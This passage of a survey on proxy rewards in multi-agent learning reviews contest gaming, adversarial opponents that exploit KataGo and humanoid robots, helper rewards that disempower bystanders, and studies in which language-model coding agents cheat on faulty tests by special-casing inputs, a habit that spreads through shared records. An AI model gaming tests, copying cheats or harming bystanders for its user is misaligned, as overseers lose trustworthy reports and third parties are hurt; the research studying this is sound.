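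The contest ranked teams only by a proxy, the reward of their own agents, although its organisers wanted agents that achieve their goals while also benefiting the other players. Teams with high scores often left the bots with low rewards. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory. Hand-written entries gamed the ranking in this way more than trained ones did, so much of the gaming came from the people who wrote the agents' rules rather than from reinforcement learning.

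The ranking also hid weaknesses. The top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others, and the winner was among the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma. Before the final, teams could adjust their agents for ten days using scores from 12 of the 51 tests, so the final was not entirely new to them. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis of 26 entries, found no trend in scores over successive episodes, as expected of agents that had stopped learning.

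Trivedi and colleagues concluded that Melting Pot remained unsolved, with room for improvement in most of its tests. In October 2026, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* presented a method that outperformed the methods it was compared with in a cooperative mining world. This is progress on a small part of the problem, since the test had two players in one world and the contest had up to 16 players in four worlds.

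### Cooking with people

The soup-making game Overcooked has become a common test of how well agents work with unfamiliar partners, because two cooks can divide the work in many ways. A cook whose training partner always passed onions over the counter may learn to wait there. It may then wait indefinitely if a new partner carries the onions around the counter instead.

Micah Carroll and colleagues paired trained agents with people in 2019. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did much worse with human partners than with one another. Agents that had trained with a model of human play learned from recorded games worked better with people. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training partners.

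Collecting human games takes effort, so later researchers looked for ways to train agents without them. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes a 2021 method by Strouse and colleagues that trains one agent with many others that learned through self-play, including saved copies from earlier in their training. The earlier copies are less skilled, so the agent plays with beginners as well as experts. The trained agent worked well with people, but only in the tasks it had trained on. It is therefore unclear how such an agent would handle a new kitchen and a new partner together.

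The 2026 method for predicting a partner's intention also outperformed the other methods compared in an Overcooked kitchen where each cook sees only the 5-by-5 grid of cells around it. The partner is often out of sight, so the agent has to guess what it is doing. All the methods faced the same 12 partners, which had different work preferences. These partners were programs, so the result is weaker evidence about people than the experiments with human players.

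Partner shift also limits what the earlier results on reward design can show. Urgun and Gungor trained their cooks in pairs and counted deliveries, which measure how well each pair worked together. A reward that produces an efficient pair could still produce cooks that work poorly with other partners.

### Opponents that search for a weakness

The strangers in these tests were not trying to defeat a particular policy, but an opponent that trains against a frozen policy can look for situations that policy handles badly, even ones that would never arise in normal play.

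In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents in contests between simulated humanoid robots. In a penalty-kick game, the goalkeeper learned to fall over and lie on the ground instead of trying to block the ball, and the kicker usually failed to score. The unfamiliar posture disrupted the kicker's movements even when the goalkeeper touched neither the kicker nor the ball. Kickers did better against this goalkeeper when the researchers hid its position from them. Information about the other agent's position had been useful in training but made the kicker perform worse here, as it did for the agent that followed the anti-expert.

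Very strong policies can have the same weakness. Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts learned the attack and used it without a computer's help.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so no such opponent could have exploited an equilibrium policy. The attack shows that KataGo had not learned an equilibrium policy, even though it was strong against ordinary opponents. The reward did not cause this failure, because winning is the true objective in Go.

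A distance term could also weaken an agent by making its movements easier to predict. The evader that led shortest-path pursuers in a loop exploited this predictability. A policy trained with a distance term need not be as rigid as those pursuers, but an opponent that learns what draws the agent closer could use it to lure the agent.

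## Proxies for helping, influence and fairness

A distance term measures only where agents are, so it can't distinguish a robot that is helping someone from one that is standing nearby, or show that one team member is doing all the work. Researchers have therefore built proxies for social aims from agents' actions, rewards and options. Potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, but designers usually want these proxies to change them, because selfish agents would otherwise settle on a bad outcome.

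This research often uses two games, Cleanup and Harvest, usually with five agents that each get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, a Melting Pot game, apples grow only if an agent cleans the river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and never in a patch that agents have emptied. In both games, an agent can give up a reward of 1 to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

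### Influence on other agents' actions

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what others do, as a proxy for coordination. Agent k's reward is αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward, α and β are weights, and

c = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent j's actions given the action agent k took. The second averages those probabilities over all the actions k could have taken. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. If j turns left half the time on average but 90% of the time after k's action, k gets a reward of about 0.37. If k's action doesn't affect j's probabilities, the reward is zero.

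The researchers tested three versions and compared the group's total reward with earlier results:

| Training reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (described below) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using the other agents' real policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using predictions of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

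Every version beat the ordinary reward, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The results exclude Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs scored very highly because four harvesters deplete the apples more slowly than five. The group's total reward is therefore itself an imperfect proxy for cooperation.

The formula doesn't measure whether the influence is welcome. An agent that blocks a corridor and forces a co-player to turn back can earn as much as one that leads it to an apple. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative. In one of their tests, an agent could free a co-player from a box, and agents with the influence reward did so in 88% of episodes, compared with 0% for agents without it. But freeing the co-player was both the helpful choice and the influential one, so the test can't show whether the reward encourages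 helping or only influence.

Influence through messages is safer, because the listener can ignore a message that doesn't help it. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, the agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that misled others would have lost its influence. Agents that meet only once lack this protection.

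An influence reward can also end up rewarding closeness. The prediction-based version rewards only influence on agents in view, because predictions about hidden agents are less accurate. The researchers note that this may encourage agents to stay near one another. They also cite video-game opponents that Guckelsberger and colleagues designed to maximise their effect on the player's future state. Those opponents stayed near the player.

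### Dislike of unequal rewards

Inequity aversion penalises an agent for earning less than others and for earning more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

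N is the number of agents, and eᵢ is a running total of agent i's rewards in which older rewards count less. The penalties use a running total because agents seldom collect apples at the same moment. The researchers liken the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, an agent whose total is 2 below everyone else's loses 10 per step, while one whose total is 2 above loses only 0.1.

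In Cleanup, the guilt penalty worked but the envy penalty did not. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned the river, since growing apples for others was the quickest way to close the gap in rewards. In Harvest, the envy penalty worked better. A single agent with it could keep the others from taking too much by fining them, but the fines wasted much of the group's reward. Delaying the guilt and envy penalties removed the benefit.

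Equal rewards don't guarantee cooperation, since rewards are also equal when everyone earns nothing. An agent can also close a gap by making others worse off. In a small two-player test by Hughes and colleagues, the player with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Agents with the envy penalty pressed it, although they gained no apples themselves. Selfish co-players can exploit agents with the guilt penalty.

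### A preferred split of reward

Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward), and Uᵢ = rᵢ − w·|θ* − θ|.

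Here θ* is the angle the agent prefers and w is a weight. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° the split is equal, and at 90° the others get everything. The angle doesn't depend on the overall size of the rewards, so one apple each and a hundred apples each both give 45°.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest. Some populations shared one preferred angle, and others had a range of angles around an average. An equality score of 1 means that everyone earned the same:

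| Preferred angle | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, agents that preferred an equal split collected almost nothing. Populations of pure altruists earned much more, but a few agents received most of it. Some agents have to eat the apples even if every agent wants the others to have them, so the population splits into permanent givers and takers. Total reward alone would not reveal this inequality. Mixed populations largely avoided the problem. However, the researchers had chosen w using altruistic populations, which may have put the 0° and 45° populations at a disadvantage.

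In one HarvestPatch population that the researchers examined closely, agents with higher preferred angles kept farther from others, although they weren't rewarded for distance. This spacing protected the apple patches. Rewarding spacing directly might produce the same behaviour in HarvestPatch, but spacing alone wouldn't get the river cleaned in Cleanup.

### Keeping another agent's options open

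A helper often doesn't know what the other agent wants. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) therefore rewards a helper for the number of different states the other agent, called the leader, could be in after n steps. Having more options is useful for most goals, though not all.

The first test used a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there so the leader could reach an apple. In the second test, the apple was in a dead end. Some helpers with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few places to go. Combining a longer horizon with more weight on later rewards prevented this.

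Counting states is impractical in large environments, so the researchers also used the entropy (unpredictability) of the leader's next action, which is easier to compute. In a game of tag, helpers trained on this measure protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers think this is because the entropy changes at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mainly when a chaser catches the leader. But a leader with a clear best move is predictable, so a helper could raise the entropy by keeping the leader undecided.

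An invented example shows how extra options can fail to help. A person stands in the middle cell of a five-cell corridor and wants to reach the east end, but a box fills the cell in between. On the north side of the person's cell, a closed door leads to an empty three-by-three room. The door is in the middle of the room's south wall, and the room has no other exit. A robot has time to open the door or remove the box, but not both.

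| Robot's choice | Cells the person can reach in 2 moves | In 4 moves | Moves to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | Unreachable |
| Open the door | 7 | 12 | Unreachable |
| Remove the box | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A robot rewarded for reachable cells opens the door and leaves the person stuck. Looking further ahead makes this mistake more attractive, whereas it had the opposite effect in the dead-end test. Straight-line distance to the goal doesn't help either, because it is 2 in every row. Path distance favours removing the box, but the robot can use it only if it knows the goal. If the goal were equally likely to be any cell that was cut off, opening the door would be the better guess, because it gives access to nine new cells, while removing the box gives access to two.

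Empowerment, a related measure, is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's next n actions and the state it ends up in. Mutual information measures how much the actions reveal about the outcome. When nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. In the example, opening the door gives about 2.8 bits and removing the box 2.3, so the robot makes the same mistake. The two measures differ when someone else controls the outcome. If another person opens and closes the door at random, the room may still be reachable, but the first person's actions have less effect on whether they get there.

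*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) approximates empowerment for assistants that suggest code. It trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose overall probability under a language model stays above a threshold, so that the assistant writes the routine part and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. If each token (a word or part of one) has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the suggestion stops after six tokens.

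In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. These are better measures of help than the proxy, because predictable code is not always what the programmer wants and may be a common mistake.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A proxy that represents one person's interests well may leave out everyone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander on 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal that moved whenever they reached it. The researchers trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment over three steps, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither received any reward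 for the bystander's empowerment.

They counted a bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened:

| What the assistant could do | Trained on empowerment | Trained to infer the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
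| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives led to clearly different rates only for the more capable assistants. When freezing was possible, the assistant that inferred the user's goal often froze a bystander who moved near the user. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant's reward was calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

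Some assistants did harm without interfering directly. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user would never need to go there. The rates count any drop in empowerment, however small, so chance may explain part of the lower rates. They also don't measure how much influence the bystanders lost.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. With more bystanders, the designer would also have to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

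### Fairness across a team

Instead of penalising gaps, a designer can use an objective that values a gain more when it goes to someone who has little. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, give agent i the objective

log Vᵢ + α · Σⱼ log Vⱼ, summed over the other agents,

where V is an agent's expected return and α is between 0 and 1. A rise from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to an agent's logarithm, while a rise from 10 to 11 adds only 0.10.

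This can make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 1. By the researchers' formula, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches log(5/4)/log(4/1), or about 0.16. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until α exceeds about 0.76, so learners could still end up defecting.

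In Cleanup with seven agents and α = 1, this objective led to about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 when agents maximised the sum of everyone's returns. Only two agents learned to harvest when maximising the sum. Promoting fairness therefore didn't reduce the total, although apples were plentiful and the researchers tested only one environment. The logarithm also requires positive returns, so the objective would need adjusting for a game in which fines can make an agent's return negative.

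Another choice is to measure how evenly agents share the work. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, use Jain's index, (Σwᵢ)² / (n · Σwᵢ²), where wᵢ is the number of tasks agent i completes and n is the number of agents. For three agents, it is 1 if they complete four tasks each and 1/3 if one agent completes all twelve. The researchers trained three simulated hospital workers to resuscitate a patient, either with a fixed penalty for unequal work or with a weight that rises whenever the index is below a target:

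| Method | Final penalty weight | Jain's index | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.33 | 83% |
| Fixed penalty | 10 | 0.43 | 87% |
| Fixed penalty | 30 | 0.47 | 90% |
| Target 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 93% |
| Target 0.65 | 5.6 | 0.64 | 90% |
| Target 0.75 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Target 0.85 | 20.0 | 0.93 | 86% |

Adjusting the weight spread the work more evenly than either fixed penalty did, but the average index still missed two of the four targets. Ekpo and colleagues nevertheless report that the agents met the constraint at least 99% of the time. With the strictest target, the weight ended at its upper limit of 20, between two fixed weights that worked much worse, so the final weight can't explain the improvement. The improvement may come from how the weight changed during training. The index also counts quick and slow tasks the same and ignores walking, so agents with equal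 counts can have put in different amounts of effort.

### Costs compared with distance

A distance term can be computed from two positions with a subtraction. Inequity aversion and social value orientation take almost as little computation, but they require access to every agent's rewards, which a robot working with people won't have. Influence requires a model of how others react. With eight possible actions and four co-players, an agent has to estimate 32 sets of action probabilities at every step. Empowerment takes the most computation, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five actions give 125 sequences over three steps and about 244 million over twelve. Empowerment also requires a simulator and knowledge of what the other agent can do.

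Terms that depend on past rewards can also undermine the theory, which assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and actions. Because inequity aversion uses running totals of past rewards, the same state and actions can earn different rewards at different times unless the state includes those totals. A second paper by Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticises fairness methods that break this assumption. It instead builds fairness into the training algorithm, with the aim of guaranteeing steady improvement towards a Nash equilibrium.

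When the true objective is measurable, a designer can use a proxy in training without letting it determine the final behaviour. Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, did this in a StarCraft battle between small teams. "Assistance" here means help for the learner, not for a person. Agents rewarded for the damage they dealt won only about half their battles, because they earned nothing for staying alive. The researchers then trained separate policies for damage and for winning, plus a controller that chose between them and learned only from wins. This system won close to 100% of battles. A robot helping a stranger has no comparable measure of success, so it would need other evidence of what the person wanted.

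## Proxy rewards in teams of language-model agents

A language model can act as an agent by writing text, such as a program, a list of moves or a message to a teammate. The true objective is often correct work, and the usual proxy is an automatic check, such as tests that a program has to pass. Designers of language-model teams also have to choose between team and individual rewards. But these agents read one another's work, so gaming can spread from one agent to another without any training.

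### Training agents with different roles

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained pairs of agents with different roles. In coding tasks, a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test for it, and both revise their work if the program fails the test. At each turn, an agent receives

α × (team reward) + (local reward for its role),

with α = 1 in all the experiments. The team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is 0.1 for code that compiles, 0.1 for code that runs without crashing and up to 0.8 for passing the trusted tests.

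The tester's local reward depends largely on whether a known correct solution passes its test. This is a weak proxy for a good test, because a correct solution also passes trivial tests that catch no bugs. The paper also lists a score for catching deliberately inserted bugs, which would help address this, but the tester's listed weights add up to 1.8 instead of 1, so it is unclear how much this score counted.

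Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train a single language model, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. In a team, the prompt includes the discussion so far, so separate runs have different prompts after the first turn. A response may then earn more only because its teammate did better. Zhao and colleagues' version, AT-GRPO, samples four responses from one agent at one turn, compares only those, and continues from the best one.

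### A distance reward with a four-turn limit

In Plan-Path, one of the tasks, two agents find a route across a 10 by 10 grid with obstacles. A tool agent writes a program that proposes a route, and a planner checks it and submits a list of moves. The team reward is 1 at the goal and otherwise the one-sided progress reward from the earlier 20-move example, calculated once per turn as a share of the starting distance, ignoring obstacles.

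An episode has at most four turns. If each turn were a single move, back-and-forth play could not pay, but the agents submit a whole list of moves each turn. Suppose they start 10 steps away and the simulator measures distance at the end of each turn:

| Plan | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Stop one step short, go back, return, arrive | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |

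The limit therefore allows agents to move back and forth, but AT-GRPO gives them no incentive to learn this because it compares responses only on the current turn's reward. Arriving earns 1, stopping one step short earns 0.9 and going back earns 0. A learner that maximised total reward over all turns could exploit the same formula by moving back and forth.

The sample settings in PettingLLMs' documentation, *Training on Planning Tasks*, leave far more room for gaming the reward, with 50 turns, a bonus of 0.05 for getting closer and a penalty of 0.01 per step. If moving away carries no extra penalty, one step forward and one back earn a net 0.03. An agent 10 steps from the goal could add 0.6 by stepping back and forth for 40 turns before going to the goal.

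Zhao and colleagues justify comparing immediate rewards by assuming that a response with a higher immediate reward is never worse in the long run. This assumption can fail when there are walls. An incomplete route that ends against a wall close to the goal earns a higher immediate reward than one that is halfway round the wall.

The table shows success rates for the larger of the two models they trained. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, LiveCodeBench tests programming and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition:

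| Agents and training | Plan-Path | Sokoban | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 12% | 9% | 22.8% | 18.3% |
| One agent, GRPO | 47% | 14% | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| Team, untrained | 71% | 16% | 28.0% | 36.6% |
| Team, GRPO | 96% | 30% | 24.2% | 33.3% |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate policy per role | 96% | 98% | 33.1% | 57.0% |

Ordinary GRPO worked as well as AT-GRPO on Plan-Path, but the two differed greatly on Sokoban. The distance reward mattered little: when the researchers rewarded only success and correctly formatted answers, the Plan-Path accuracy of a team with one shared policy fell from 93% to 89%. A designer could reasonably accept that loss to avoid the risks of a distance reward.

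The trained agents also depended on their roles. With the smaller model, swapping the two agents' policies cut Plan-Path accuracy from 96% to 6%. Agents trained alone reached only 16% when paired.

Both team and individual rewards can fail when agents report findings. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), agents looked for contradictions in a shared collection of documents. Training with either reward made them report more pairs of statements as contradictory, but the share that were correct fell sharply. With an individual reward, an agent can gain from a doubtful claim while the error harms the group. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) assigns credit more finely, with separate rewards for sharing information, requesting it and answering privately.

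### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how gaming spreads among agents that write code. The 17 preregistered experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, a total that counts an agent once for each round it played. The models' weights were fixed, so gaming spread through what agents read and not through reward updates.

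Each agent received a programming problem and visible tests, which served as the proxy for correct work. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the problem, while cheating agents made the test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

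In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Most versions labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The main results were:

| Situation | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First round, empty shared record | 33% | 7% of agents working alone |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
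| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% | – |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| Network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% | 2% without one |

The 33% cheating rate in the first row was due to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid gave lone agents the same sentence, and 30 of 68 cheated. Being in a team was not enough to cause the cheating, since only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when Vaid removed the sentence.

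The cheats behind the 94% arose during the experiment, so some problems may just have been tempting to several teammates. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. The cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, rose from 44% to 96% when it could see one accepted cheat. Two other OpenAI models also cheated more often when they could see one: gpt-4.1 did so in 86% of cases instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58% instead of 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in this situation and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

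The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. This 34% is hard to interpret alone, since about as many agents cheated in the first experiment with an empty record. In a more direct comparison, agents saw the same cheat with different labels. 96% copied it when the record marked it as accepted, and 68% still did with an added line about an audit that had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater.

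Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission to cheat and a method for doing it. The effect of the labels supports the role of permission. Having a method would explain why most agents copied even a rejected cheat, since it was the only code they had seen pass the faulty test.

The carry-over to a new problem happened within one conversation. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

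Vaid put one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The figures for spread through networks therefore come from a single problem, and it is unclear how often a cheat would spread this way.

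Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned the team in a chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. With unlabelled cheats, a second warning cut the number of cheaters from 12 to 2 out of 80. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The first cheat in a team can come from training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning led small models to game their rewards, and those models then led stronger ones to do the same through shared code and memory. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study, so Claude's perfect record in Vaid's experiments may not hold for other versions or settings.

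### Whether group rewards teach agents to give up their own score

Vaid's agents cheated to pass their own tests. In September 2026, agents under evaluation gave up their own scores to help other agents, which prompted a debate about what multi-agent training teaches.

One hypothesis is that this behaviour comes from training on a summed group reward, where every agent receives the total of all the agents' scores. Suppose five agents each have a 30% chance of solving their own problem, which is worth 1. One agent could abandon its problem and share findings that raise each teammate's chance by 10 percentage points. This would lower its own expected score by 0.3 and raise its teammates' combined expected score by 0.4. An individual reward discourages this, but under a summed reward the agent's expected reward rises by 0.1. Helping is more likely to increase the summed reward when problems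 are hard and groups are large.

If the habit persists when scores are no longer shared, the agent loses 0.3 and gets nothing in return. This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would be competently pursuing a goal that had earned reward only in training. The hypothesis applies only to agents that had their own scores to give up during training, which excludes helpers that never submit answers.

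The rival explanation is that agents obey instructions they find in their environment. In many systems, a coordinating agent divides up the work. If training rewards the other agents for the coordinator's result, they may do best by following instructions without working out how these serve the group. Such an agent might later give up its score because a message told it to. This explanation doesn't fit systems that train only the coordinator. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained theirs this way.

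Zarov and colleagues partly tested the group-reward hypothesis by training a lead agent and up to eight specialists, all using the same model, on the sum of the agents' rewards. They also penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than allowed. Over 200 training steps, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. However, the agents shared their reward, so helping was not a sacrifice.

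The researchers then tested the model in games that were not part of its training. If summed rewards taught a general willingness to bear costs for others, cooperation should have grown with training, but the results were mixed:

- In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed 49% of their tokens to the group at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at the end.
- In a stag hunt, where cooperation pays only if enough agents join in, the share choosing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%. Their reasoning dwelt increasingly on the safety of the guaranteed payoff.
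- In a story about a crew of eight running out of air, two had to leave and die so that the others could live. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190, but in 2 of the 30 runs at step 200 too few did.

Self-sacrifice was already present at step 50, the earliest step tested, and did not clearly increase afterwards. These results are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, though the games differ from a real task in which an agent could submit its own answer.

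Individual rewards can also change how agents treat others. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning made initially cooperative language models opportunistic in social dilemmas, where individual incentives conflict with the common good.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could score agents individually and vary the benefit to others independently of the instructions:

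| Situation | If group reward is the cause | If obedience is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A sacrifice would help others, but nobody asks for it | Agent gives up its score | Agent keeps its score |
| A message asks for a sacrifice that would help nobody | Agent keeps its score | Agent gives up its score |

Asking an agent to make a sacrifice that really would help others cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the agent will agree. Researchers would also need to train copies of one model with the same tasks and messages but different rewards, based on individual rewards, summed rewards or the coordinator's result. If only the copy trained on summed rewards made sacrifices without being asked, that would be strong evidence for the group-reward hypothesis.

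## Testing a proxy and limiting its exploitation

A designer testing for reward gaming must decide which policies to compare. One formal definition compares every pair of policies an agent could follow, while another compares the trained agent with ordinary behaviour.

### Proxies that never rank policies wrongly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if a policy with a higher expected proxy return never has a lower expected true return. A proxy is hackable if at least one pair of policies, π and π′, breaks this rule:

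J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected return.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a combination with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner than one with a lower score. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

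This works because the robot chooses among eight fixed combinations. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts action probabilities, which gives a continuous range of policies. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans the other rooms, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom now favours the first robot, 0.6 to 0.5, although the first robot's work is worth 0.6 and the second's is worth 1.5.

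Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If all stochastic policies are allowed and neither reward is constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds when only policies with near-optimal proxy scores are considered. Potential-based shaping meets this condition relative to the task reward, but most other distance terms do not.

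A hackable proxy may not lead to gaming, since training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict.

Their theorem concerns one learner. With several learners, a designer can apply the definition to one agent at a time, holding the others' policies fixed, but the result may depend on those policies. In the invented chase from the opening section, the pursuers catch the prey only if both cut it off. A catch gives each pursuer a reward of 12, but a pursuer gives up 3 in closeness reward by cutting the prey off instead of trailing it. If its partner always cuts the prey off, a pursuer gains 12 − 3 = 9 by joining in, and the reward ranks its choices correctly. If the partner does so only 10% of the time, joining in changes the pursuer's expected reward by 1.2 − 3 = −1.8, so the reward favours trailing, although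 trailing never produces a catch.

### A correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to ordinary behaviour, which it calls the base policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

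"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" includes a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among simulated human drivers. The true objective is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

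A closeness proxy can fail in the same way. Suppose a pursuer earns 1 for every step it spends within a metre of the prey. A tackle from that range succeeds half the time. The prey ends up out of range either way, because it escapes after a miss and the simulator moves it elsewhere after a catch. Here are three ways to play:

| | Ordinary play | Shadowing | Faster pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out of range | 80% | 5% | 60% |
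| Steps in range, tackling | 16% | 0% | 32% |
| Steps in range, not tackling | 4% | 95% | 8% |
| Average proxy reward per step | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Catches per 100 steps | 8 | 0 | 16 |

In ordinary play, if each tackle counts as half a catch, the correlation between the proxy and catches is

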